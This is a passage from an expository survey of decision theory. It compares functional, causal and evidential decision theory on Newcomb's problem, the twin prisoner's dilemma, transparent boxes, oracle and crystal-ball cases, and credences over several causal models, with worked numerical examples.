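Subjunctive dependence offers a principled way to take one box and also smoke, because it determines which correlations remain under an intervention. The forecast depends on L because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, but the gene and the cancer do not depend on L, since a gene does no such modelling. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. In the earlier smoking example, it values smoking at −15 and abstaining at −16, as CDT does. Even in Neal's variant, where the lesion influences people's decision rules, setting L cuts the arrow from the lesion to the reasoning.

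Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments: one to take only one box, offered before the predictor examines the agent, and one never to smoke. The agent would accept the first, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it would not prevent cancer. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards. But they differ in what an early commitment would achieve, and a two-boxer can accept this while denying that it bears on a choice made after the examination.

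### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, setting the policy and setting L lead to the same recommendation. The recommendations differ when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. These are the amounts in Newcomb's table, with the twin's cooperation replacing the prediction that the agent will take one box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent.

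MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which the players are two computers with identical source code, and each compiles the code into a policy. They point out that "setting my policy" could mean two different operations.

Someone might alter the compiled program on one machine only. The relevant arrows are

Source → Policy, Source → Twin's policy,

along with an arrow from each policy to that player's act. Setting the agent's policy cuts the arrow from the source and leaves the twin as it was. If the twin cooperates with probability 0.5, cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000, so the agent defects. This is the physical notion of causation, which is also Pearl's.

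Or we might suppose that this source code compiles differently wherever it runs. The graph then has the arrow

Policy → Twin's policy.

Cooperating is now worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | One box | Cooperate |
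| CDT | Set the act | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Set the policy in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Set the policy in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

An engineer could make both machines cooperate by editing the source code before either compiled it, which would be an ordinary physical intervention on Source. A follower of FDT instead holds the source code fixed and supposes that the same code has a different output. For the same reason, L does not have to come before the forecast in time, unlike Spohn's decision node. Two civilisations that had never been in contact could both depend on L.

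### What follows from a logical intervention

If a function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate taking both boxes, a follower of FDT then has to suppose that the function outputs "two boxes" on that input, which is impossible, and work out what else would be different.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that revises an agent's probabilities on the supposition that a given mathematical sentence is true, but they say they cannot define one. They instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on L, and apply Pearl's surgery to that graph. They describe learning such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues go further and say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could find out what it needs to know. Experimenters can randomly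 assign acts or train people in different policies, but they cannot make the same code compute something else.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, adds more specific worries. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. The agent must also remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something arithmetic rules out, so its revised beliefs violate the laws of probability. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of James Joyce's that requires those beliefs to obey these laws.

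It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT had a different output in this problem should involve supposing that its outputs in other problems were different too. If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of choosing a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false. An agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output. People already seem to do this when they notice that someone is predicting them.

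The reply partly explains how an agent can consider both outputs while deliberating, since it doesn't yet know which one is impossible. But someone unsure about a conjecture can simply condition on its being false, whereas FDT has to intervene on L by cutting the arrows into it. If the agent only conditioned on L, any lesion that influenced people's reasoning would become relevant again, and the agent would give up smoking. So the comparison with conjectures doesn't settle which arrows to draw from L, and FDT's recommendation depends on those arrows.

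Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model of that function changing.

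When the predictor has examined the agent, I think this objection would be easy to answer if it were stated in terms of the policy node, because a different agent would have produced different examination results by ordinary causation.

 

Setting the policy in a physical graph captures this. Only the twin and predictors who obtained the agent's code in some other way require more. Under Schwarz's suggestion, an agent therefore still one-boxes but no longer cooperates with its twin.

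As another substitute, MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the policy instead of setting it. This needs only a probability distribution, and it recommends both one-boxing and cooperation. They think it departs from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But a large part of FDT's appeal was the prospect of one-boxing *and* smoking, so giving that up would be a considerable loss for many of its supporters.

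### Schwarz's father and son

Schwarz also argues that FDT can give bad advice even when it is clear what depends on its output. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT, who chooses not to have children.

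A commenter replied that if father and son always decide alike, a son who declines could not exist, so the case in which CDT does better is contradictory. If they only tend to decide alike, the commenter argued, FDT still makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the second version, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

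The son's decision cannot affect his own birth, just as the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box. A follower of FDT accepts the unusual conclusion in both cases. Someone who takes one box but finds the advice to the son absurd has to explain the difference. They might point out that the son already knows he exists, while the agent does not know whether the box is full.

Schwarz thinks changing what agents care about is a simpler way to get the benefits of cooperation. If each twin valued the other's money as much as their own, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth $2,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth $1,001,000, compared with $2,000 for defecting. CDT would then recommend cooperation without any logical nodes. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's caring agent still takes both boxes, but he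 says such situations practically never arise.

### Sjölander's measure of performance

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Sjölander offers a way to make claims of this kind exact. Let T be the decision theory that an agent follows, and M the agent's subjective model of the world, including its estimates of what each act would bring. C now stands for the other traits that the predictor uses, such as age and education. The arrows are

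The causal graph has arrows from C to T, M, A and P, from T to M, A and P, from M to A, and from both A and P to U.

Followers of EDT and CDT use their usual formulas, but calculate the expectations from M. Keeping M separate from the rest of the graph allows an agent's estimates to be wrong. It also allows the agent's decision theory to influence those estimates, since followers of CDT may think harder about causal effects.

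To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to adopt one of them, perhaps through education. He measures a theory t by the average payoff that would result, E[U | do(T = t)]. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if the relevant estimates are correct and the theory affects the payoff only through the act. The smoking lesion meets these conditions.

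Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because of the arrow T → P. The measure becomes

E[U | do(T = t)] = $1,000 × Pr(A = two | do(T = t)) + $1,000,000 × Pr(P = one | do(T = t)).

Suppose that everyone taught CDT takes both boxes and everyone taught EDT takes one. Let Δ be the effect of the theory on the forecast:

Δ = Pr(P = two | do(T = CDT)) − Pr(P = two | do(T = EDT)).

Teaching CDT gains $1,000 per person from the transparent box and loses $1,000,000 × Δ from the opaque one. CDT therefore earns more if

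Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor identifies people's theories correctly 95% of the time, then Δ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Teaching EDT yields $950,000 per person and teaching CDT yields $51,000. If the predictor bases its forecasts only on height, Δ is 0 and teaching CDT yields $1,000 more per person. The two yield the same amount at the threshold Δ = 0.001, where switching everyone from EDT to CDT would change one forecast in a thousand.

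The same threshold appears in EDT's own calculation, but there it applies to a different quantity. EDT recommends one box if

Pr(P = two | A = two) − Pr(P = two | A = one) > 0.001.

In the running example this difference is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81. It measures how strongly the act is correlated with the forecast, whereas Δ measures how much teaching a theory would change the forecast. If the predictor bases the forecast on height, the correlation can be large even though teaching a theory would not change the forecast. An agent who follows EDT then takes one box and earns less as a result, much as in the smoking lesion problem.

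Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts. Every theory that gives everyone the same advice then earns the same as either EDT or CDT, so FDT would tie with EDT. Theories that tell people to choose at random can do slightly better, as random choice did against Neal's predictor who runs several simulations.

### Good choices or good dispositions

A two-boxer can accept all of Sjölander's results. The policy-maker acts before the predictor examines anyone, and so can use the measure to decide which theory to teach people who will later meet the predictor. Even under CDT, the policy-maker should teach them to take one box if Δ is large enough. But the two-boxer denies that this makes one-boxing the rational choice for someone whose box is already full or empty.

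Schwarz draws a similar distinction. An engineer who wants to build agents that earn as much as possible over their lifetimes should consider how the agents' dispositions affect the situations they will face. Sjölander's policy-maker is in the same position. We can also compare the theories' results in a given situation, however the agent came to be in it. Schwarz prefers this test, on which CDT generally does better, but admits that he can't prove it is the right one.

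Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should recommend its own use. CDT advises agents to stop following it before they meet a predictor, but to keep following it if the predictor has already examined them. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this and see nothing irrational in it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that the correct theory could be one we should hide from people we love.

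Schwarz replies that whether a theory is worth having depends on the environment. If somebody punished agents for following FDT, a sensible engineer would not build agents that follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that environment unfair because it penalises agents for how they reason, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it foresees and will pay anyone who predictably takes one box. Sjölander's assumption that theories with the same advice lead to the same forecasts likewise excludes predictors who reward a theory for its own sake. But a two-boxer can also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can no longer affect. Schwarz sees no neutral definition of fairness that would settle the matter.

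Sjölander's measure at least makes precise the common claim that CDT "does better" in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who says this must either hold the forecast fixed or believe that the agent's decision theory has almost no effect on it.

### Several acts in a row

The choice between act and policy becomes more complicated when an agent acts repeatedly and learns something after each act. Everitt and colleagues find that EDT then splits into two theories, depending on whether the agent conditions on its next act alone or on its whole plan for the future, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

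The example extends the kitten and parasite story. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent can first see a doctor for a guaranteed cure, which lowers its utility by 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor always meets a kitten if healthy, but only 20% of the time if infected. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and the illness −10. Both versions of EDT recommend leaving the kitten alone, so the remaining question is whether to see the doctor.

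Take 100 agents who skip the doctor. Of the 50 infected ones, 40 meet no kitten and fall ill. The other 10 meet one, and 2 of them leave it alone, as do 40 of the 50 healthy agents. An agent who conditions only on skipping the doctor expects a 40% chance of falling ill at once. It expects a 60% chance of meeting a kitten, in which case leaving it alone would reduce the probability of infection to 2 in 42. The total is

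0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10) ≈ −4.3.

This is worse than −4, so the agent goes to the doctor.

An agent who conditions on its whole plan also counts its intention to leave any kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy. In the model, agents who meet no kitten still make a second choice, which has no consequences and is equally likely to go either way, so 20 of those 40 agents match the plan by chance. In total, 20 + 2 + 40 = 62 agents act as planned, and 22 of them are infected. The plan is worth −10 × 22/62, or about −3.5, so the agent stays away from the doctor because of what it would do with a kitten it has not met.

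CDT does not split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting all of an agent's future acts gives the same probabilities for its next observation as setting only the next act. Each intervention cuts the arrows into the acts it sets, so setting later acts provides no evidence about the parasite.

This is compatible with the difference between CDT and updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem, because Everitt and colleagues intervene on a series of acts, one after another, in a graph with no separate node for the policy. MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the policy itself, which the predictor has examined, so the intervention also changes the forecast.

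A follower of CDT who acts more than once can get a similar result by acting early. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will fine it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor expects it to take one box, and the agent gets $700,000 instead of the $501,000 it would otherwise expect. Followers of either version of EDT refuse to sign because they already expect to take one box, which is worth $990,000 to them if the predictor errs 1% of the time.

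## Choosing with evidence about the outcome or the prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor forecast or how much money the choice will bring. If the agent learns one of these first, it knows the value of a node other than its act, and conditioning on that node can block some paths in the graph and open others.

### Transparent boxes

In a variant called transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor has put it there if and only if it forecast that the agent would take one box on seeing the million. With the extra arrow P → A, and without the node for the predictor's method, the graph is

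Policy → A, Policy → P, P → A, A → U, P → U.

In the ordinary problem, EDT favours taking one box because of the path A ← Policy → P → U. The forecast, P, is the middle node of a chain on this path, so knowing P blocks the path. The new arrow creates another non-causal path, A ← P → U, but knowing P blocks that one too, because P is a common cause of A and U. Only the causal path A → U remains, and along it taking both boxes adds $1,000. An agent who sees the million can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes.

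An agent who chooses a policy without updating on what it sees reaches a different answer. Suppose agents always carry out their policies, and the predictor is right 95% of the time about how an agent would respond to a full box. There are four policies:

| Act if the box is full | Act if the box is empty | Expected payoff when we set the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $950,050 |
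| One box | One box | 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $50,050 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is visible and to take the $1,000 otherwise. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues value this policy at $990,010 and always taking both boxes at $11,000.

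To get this result, the agent must choose a policy instead of an act and also evaluate its policies as if it had not yet looked. If we instead set the policy and then condition on the box being full, the policies that take one box are worth $1,000,000 and those that take two are worth $1,001,000.

Before the examination, followers of EDT and CDT would both accept a binding commitment to take only one box if they see the million. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same benefit without a commitment by acting as it would have committed itself to act. But such an agent gives up $1,000 while looking at a million that it would keep in either case. One-boxers in the ordinary problem can at least say that their choice makes it likely that the million is there, but they can't say so here because the agent already knows that it is.

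### A forecast that the agent can falsify

In some versions of the story, the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, whatever the agent sees. Some agents might take just that box when they see it is empty, and both boxes when they see it is full. If the predictor forecasts that such an agent will take one box, the box is full and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two, the box is empty and the agent takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so even a perfectly skilled predictor could not have a good record with such agents.

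An agent with the opposite rule takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, so either prediction comes true. The predictor then can't be wrong, but the setup no longer determines whether the box is full.

Both difficulties come from a cycle. If the forecast depends on the act and the act depends on the forecast, the graph contains A → P → A, and causal graphs can't contain cycles. Treating the arrows as correlations doesn't help. We can't stipulate that forecasts match acts 99% of the time and also let agents respond to forecasts however they like, because a population of agents who take one box only when the opaque box is empty would make the 99% figure false.

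One solution, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to Christopher Meacham, is to forbid agents from following such rules. MacDermott and colleagues themselves let the forecast depend on the agent's policy instead of its act. The arrows Policy → P, Policy → A and P → A form no cycle, whatever the policy is. The predictor can then foresee that the troublesome agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it leaves the box empty. The agent takes only that box and gets nothing, but the forecast was correct because it was about what the agent would do if the box were full.

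The repair makes the predictor's record harder to check. When the box is full, we can see whether the agent takes one box as forecast, but when it is empty, the agent never faces the situation the forecast was about. To test the forecasts that leave the box empty, someone would have to set P, for example by secretly filling the box.

### Learning an effect of the act

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls choices "exotic" when the agent has evidence about an effect of the choice, perhaps from an oracle or a crystal ball. Seeing into a transparent box is different, because the box's contents are not an effect of the agent's choice.

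Newcomb's predictor examines the causes of the act, but an oracle has foreknowledge, which Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defines as knowledge caused by the future events themselves. The graph therefore has an arrow from the outcome to the oracle's report. If the agent listens to the oracle, another arrow runs from the report to the act and completes a cycle. Intervening to set the act removes the arrow from the report to the act, so the resulting graph has no cycle.

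In Stern's birthweight problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby. Underweight babies have a better outlook if their mothers smoked, because smoking may be the reason for their low weight. Real birth records show the same pattern. The woman must decide whether to start smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant.

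Let G be the genetic condition, W the baby's weight and A the choice whether to smoke. F is again the node for an outside intervention on the act. The graph is

F → A → W ← G.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of babies have the condition and all of them are underweight. Of the other babies, 75% are underweight if the mother smokes and 25% if she doesn't.

If someone makes 1,000 pregnant women smoke, 200 babies with the condition and 600 without it are underweight, so 25% of the underweight babies have the condition. If someone prevents the same women from smoking, 200 babies with the condition and 200 without it are underweight, so 50% of the underweight babies have it.

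Suppose the condition has utility −100, smoking has utility −1, and low weight does no further harm. A woman who treats her choice as an intervention and also conditions on what the oracle tells her values smoking at −1 − 25 = −26 and abstaining at −50. She therefore takes up smoking, although smoking cannot change her baby's genes.

This happens because W is a collider, so knowing the baby's weight opens the path from F to G. Glymour and Meek's proposal relies on that path being blocked. Therefore, treating choices as interventions and then maximising conditional expected payoff does not always give CDT's recommendations.

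A known collider poses no problem for their proposal if the act is not one of the collider's causes. Stern imagines a planet where two genes make people short. One also inclines them to smoke, and the other also causes lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short and dislikes smoking. Abstaining is evidence against his having the smoking gene, and so for his having the cancer gene, which means EDT gives him a reason to smoke. But an intervention on his smoking would give him no evidence about either gene, even though he knows his height.

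### Updating before surgery or after it

The woman can avoid the mistake by using the oracle's news before she sets the act. Suppose she originally thought she was equally likely to smoke or abstain. The probability of an underweight baby was then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The two orders of calculation give:

Update, then set either act: Pr(G | W = low) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

Set smoking, then update: Pr(G | do(A = smoke), W = low) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4

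Set abstaining, then update: Pr(G | do(A = abstain), W = low) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2

If she updates first, smoking is worth about −34.3 and abstaining about −33.3, so she abstains, as CDT recommends. Her prior probability of smoking affects the 1/3 but not the difference of 1 between the acts.

All three calculations divide the same 0.2, the probability that the baby has the condition and is underweight, by the probability of low weight. Setting the act changes the probability of low weight because smoking affects weight. If the act did not affect what the evidence was about, setting the act would leave the probability of the evidence unchanged, and we would divide by the same number whether we conditioned on the evidence before or after setting the act. Gallow uses this argument to prove that the order matters only for evidence about the act's effects. The order makes no difference with transparent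 boxes, because the act does not affect the prediction.

In structural equations, updating first means that the woman revises her probabilities for the error terms and then sets A, as in Sjölander's counterfactuals. The baby's weight may then change. Suppose any baby that would be underweight without smoking would also be underweight with it. In our figures, a third of the underweight babies would then have had a normal weight if their mothers had abstained. Updating first treats the oracle's report as evidence about what will happen, not as a guarantee that it would happen whatever the woman did.

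### Hitchcock's crystal balls and time travellers

Hitchcock recommends the other order, setting the act and then conditioning on what the crystal ball shows. The simplest example supports him. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a crystal ball shows that the agent's lungs will be black:

Smoking → Black lungs → Cancer.

Once we know the lungs will be black, the path is blocked, so an intervention to smoke is no evidence of cancer. According to Hitchcock's rule, an agent who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke. Stern finds this intuitive, since the agent's lungs will turn black anyway.

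Gallow thinks this reasoning confuses "my lungs will blacken" with "my lungs will blacken whatever I do". If hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs, then an agent who hears the news and smokes probably dies because of that choice. An agent who abstains has good reason to think the oracle was wrong. Gallow therefore thinks the agent shouldn't assume the news is true while deliberating.

Hitchcock also applies his rule to a time traveller in a story by Andy Egan. The traveller can send fire engines back to save the Library of Alexandria, or go back alone and steal one book before the fire. History shows that the library burned, so Egan thinks the traveller should steal the book. Hitchcock gives the outcome three values, according to whether no books, one book or all the books survive. The traveller knows that not all the books survived.

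Suppose the fire engines have a 50% chance of saving every book and otherwise save none, while the theft has a 90% chance of saving one book. Without the historical record, the fire engines are the much better choice. If we set each act and then rule out the survival of the whole library, the fire engines save nothing and the theft still has a 90% chance of saving one book, so the rule favors the theft, as Egan does.

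It is less convincing in a story that Gallow uses. An agent and their sister each have a Christmas present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one of the presents, and an oracle says that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. If we set the act and then condition, the probability that the agent gets the toy is 1 if they put the sticker on their own present and 0 if they put it on their sister's. Hitchcock's rule therefore requires the agent to put the sticker on their own present.

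But the presents are already wrapped, so the sticker doesn't change what is inside them. Gallow imagines the sister valuing the toy at $100 and paying $90 to put the sticker on her own present. Anyone who had looked inside the presents would think she was wasting her money, whichever one held the toy. Two-boxers use the same argument about the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist who accepts it in Newcomb's problem can hardly reject it here, though an evidentialist can reject it in both cases.

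Gallow concludes that Glymour and Meek misdiagnosed the dispute between EDT and CDT. Even if everyone agreed that choices are interventions, people would still disagree about where it is rational to put the sticker.

Updating first has its own difficulties when the oracle's news is about the outcome the agent wants. Suppose a pauper going into battle has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and 10% without it, but the armour would cost their life savings. An oracle says the pauper will survive. If the savings are worth 1 and survival 10, buying is worth 10 and not buying 11 under Hitchcock's rule, so the pauper goes without armour. If we update first and then recalculate survival from the original chances, buying is worth 9 and not buying 2, the same as without the oracle's prediction.

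Gallow's version of CDT adds the requirement that setting an act to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Sjölander's equations also satisfy this requirement. Let b be the pauper's confidence that they will buy the armour. Buying is then worth 9 + b and not buying is worth 11 − 9b, so the pauper should buy if b is more than 0.2 and keep the money if it is less. Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but points out that this also happens in problems without oracles.

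### Stern's revised rule

Stern wants to keep the idea that choices are interventions and still get CDT's recommendations in cases like the birthweight problem. His solution is to treat the oracle's evidence as an intervention too. The woman sets A as before, but instead of conditioning on W = low, she sets W to low. This cuts the arrows into W from both smoking and the genetic condition, so

Pr(G | do(A = a), do(W = low)) = Pr(G) = 0.2

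for both acts. Smoking is worth −21 and abstaining −20, so she abstains.

The rule never creates a misleading correlation of this kind. Nothing in the graph causes the intervention on W, so that intervention can't be a common effect of the act and something else, and conditioning on it doesn't open any path.

Stern's other example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, shows how the rule differs from Hitchcock's. A burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. Your crystal ball shows your front door lying on the ground tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, the chance that the burglar chose your house is only 1 in 1,000, but if you don't, a burglary is the likely explanation. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should kick the door down if you hate being burgled enough. Under Stern's rule, the chance of burglary is 1 in 1,000 either way, so you should not hurt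 your foot by kicking the door.

The rule has to be extended when the oracle is vague. For example, someone might learn that their lungs will be either moderately or severely blackened, but not which. No intervention can set the lungs to "one or the other", so Stern uses a weaker manipulation that only rules out healthy lungs. The graph and the original probabilities don't determine how likely each remaining possibility should then be, and Stern doesn't settle how to choose between the possible answers.

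### What counts as a choice

Under the revised rule, the woman calculates as if something unrelated to her choice or her baby's genes had caused the low weight. The oracle did not tell her this, and Stern agrees that she has no reason to believe it, so he needs to explain why she should base her choice on it.

Stern bases his explanation on a conception of choice that he traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929, Ramsey wrote that someone making a decision must treat their present volition as irrelevant to past events, even though other people may treat it as a sign of them. Stern extends this to everything the agent considers settled. Usually that includes only past and present facts, and treating the act as an intervention already makes it irrelevant to them. Once an oracle has foretold part of the future, that part is settled too, so the agent must also treat the choice as irrelevant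 to it.

To get CDT's recommendations in every case, Stern needs both this requirement and the requirement that choices be interventions. With this requirement alone, smoking could still count as evidence of the gene in the smoking lesion problem, because the agent doesn't know whether they carry the gene, so it is not settled for them. The agent would then abstain.

He admits that the rule departs from the standard Bayesian principle of conditioning on exactly what one has learned, and that this might lead to a new argument against CDT. That seems right, because causal decision theorists who follow Glymour and Meek now have to describe both the act and the evidence differently, and they have no reason for this that an evidentialist would accept.

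Stern's later requirement that the objective chances favour none of the options gives this conception some support. In our figures, the oracle's news raises the chance that the woman will smoke from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3,

so if the news really depends on what she will do, she no longer has a genuine choice. She can deliberate only about the possibility that the baby will be underweight for some independent reason.

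Gallow tests the rule with a choice between $1 and $100. An oracle announces that in ten minutes the agent will be $100 richer. If we hold that outcome fixed by intervention, the agent ends up $100 richer whichever sum they take, so the rule permits taking the $1. Stern replies that this agent can be certain the evidence depends on the choice, so the choice is not genuine and no standard of rationality applies to it. But most people would say the agent should take the $100, and failing to answer such an easy question is a weakness in a theory.

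### Whether such cases are too remote

Nobody has a reliable crystal ball, and David Lewis thought our intuitions about cases involving one were too foggy to count for or against a theory of rational choice. On this view, a causal decision theorist could accept Glymour and Meek's proposal for ordinary decisions and ignore the birthweight problem.

Stern answers that some people believe in psychics and have to make decisions based on that belief. Decision theory already applies to people with other unjustified beliefs, such as those who think the earth is flat. He also agrees with Lewis that foreknowledge is at least logically possible, so a complete theory should cover it.

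His most practical answer is that the same problem can arise without an oracle, when people use a statistical model that leaves out some of what they know. Suppose a published model relates smoking, a gene, the later state of the lungs and cancer. A test shows a patient that their lungs are already black and will stay black. The model has no variable for the present state of the lungs, so the natural way to enter the result is as a value of the later state, which is an effect of smoking in the model. Doctors and economic policy-makers often have to fit particular facts into general models in this way.

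Stern's rule gives the right advice in the birthweight example but the wrong probability. Suppose a woman who has never smoked learns from a scan that her baby is already small and will stay small, but her doctor's model includes only weight at birth. If the doctor sets the act and then conditions on low birthweight, the model favors taking up smoking. Stern's rule favors not smoking, but it puts the chance of the genetic condition at 20%, the same as for any baby, although half of the underweight babies of non-smokers have it. If the doctor added a node for the baby's present size, they could condition on the scan in the ordinary way and get the right chance, which is 50% whether or not she starts smoking now.

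## When the agent is unsure which probabilities the graph should carry

The doctor's model went wrong because it lacked a variable. An agent can also be unsure which probabilities to assign to a graph that has every variable and arrow it needs. The running example stipulates that half of all agents are predisposed to one-boxing. Real players would have to estimate that figure, and two of them could disagree about it even if they drew the same arrows.

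Philosophers call an agent's own probabilities credences, as distinct from objective chances, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. Sjölander draws the same distinction by giving the agent's model its own node. An agent who knows the chances can adopt them as credences. Otherwise the agent has to average over the candidate chances, and an independence that holds under every candidate can fail under the average.

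### Two forecasters

In an example of Stern's, two meteorologists make forecasts for 31 July. The agent is certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are causally unconnected, so the graph has two nodes and no arrows. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.4. Both treat the events as independent. The agent knows that one of them is right about both chances and considers each equally likely to be right.

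The agent's credence in bad air is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the same goes for rain. On the day, the agent looks out of a window in New Orleans and sees rain. The pessimist had considered this twice as likely as the optimist had, so the agent's credence that the pessimist is right rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3,

and the credence in bad air rises to

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

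The rain is evidence about whom to believe, and therefore about the air on the other side of the world. This reasoning is good, but the resulting credences violate the Markov condition, which requires two nodes with no path between them to be independent. Stern concludes that the condition limits which chances an agent may consider possible given a graph, but does not apply to the agent's credences.

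The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose X and Y are independent in two models, which give X the probabilities x₁ and x₂ and Y the probabilities y₁ and y₂. If the agent has credence w in the first model and 1 − w in the second, then

Pr(X, Y) − Pr(X) × Pr(Y) = w × (1 − w) × (x₁ − x₂) × (y₁ − y₂).

For the forecasters this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, the difference between 0.40 and 0.36. An agent who gives both models some probability will treat X and Y as independent only if the models give the same probabilities for at least one of them. Stern's dissertation cites an equivalent condition that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved.

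Someone who wants to keep the Markov condition for credences might say that the graph is missing a path, perhaps from a remote cause that affects the weather in both cities. Stern answers that both forecasters treat the events as independent, which is good reason to think the events share no cause. The example also works with events even further apart, such as rain in New Orleans and a European team winning the next World Cup. Someone might also suggest that the forecasts are a collider and that the agent conditioned on it by reading them. But the forecasts came before the weather, so they are not effects of it. They could still be a collider if one hidden factor influenced both the forecasts and the rain, and another influenced both the forecasts and the air, but nothing in the story requires such factors.

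We could restore the independence by adding a node representing which forecaster is right, with arrows to the rain and the air, much as Yudkowsky added a node for the product that two calculators compute. The result would be a Bayesian network for the agent's beliefs but not a causal graph, since a hypothesis about the chance of rain doesn't cause rain.

### An intervention that is evidence about the forecast

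The same thing can happen in front of the boxes. Suppose two psychologists have studied people like the agent. Both accept the four-node graph, and both agree that the agent is about to intervene, so that the node F is not idle. They disagree about the numbers:

| | Chance of a one-boxing predisposition | Chance that the opaque box is full | Chance that an intervening agent sets the act to one box |
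|---|---|---|---|
| First psychologist | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Second psychologist | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

Intervening to take one box is worth $860,000 in the first psychologist's model and $140,000 in the second's, and intervening to take two is worth $1,000 more in each. The intervention provides no information about the forecast in either model.

But the agent trusts the psychologists equally, and setting the act to one box would be evidence for the first. The agent's credence in the first psychologist would rise to 0.9, or fall to 0.1 after setting the act to two. Therefore

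Pr(million | F = set to one) = 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788

Pr(million | F = set to two) = 0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.212.

Taking one box is now worth $788,000, and taking both is worth $213,000. Under Glymour and Meek's method, taking one box is still better by $575,000, even though the agent is certain of the graph and of intervening.

This adapts a calculation in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, where Schwarz shows that an intervention can raise an agent's credence in an outcome from 0.5 to 0.82 even though it doesn't affect that outcome. He thinks the result refutes Glymour and Meek's idea that EDT and CDT share a formula.

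A defender of that idea could say that intervening is only a supposition. The agent would be certain that F is idle and ask what would happen if it were not. The intervention then has probability zero in every model, so the agent can learn nothing from it. Stern thinks this abandons the shared formula, because conditional probability is undefined for an event with zero probability. The agent would be asking what a hypothetical act would lead to, as CDT does, instead of what to expect given the act they will actually perform.

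### Evaluating the act inside each model

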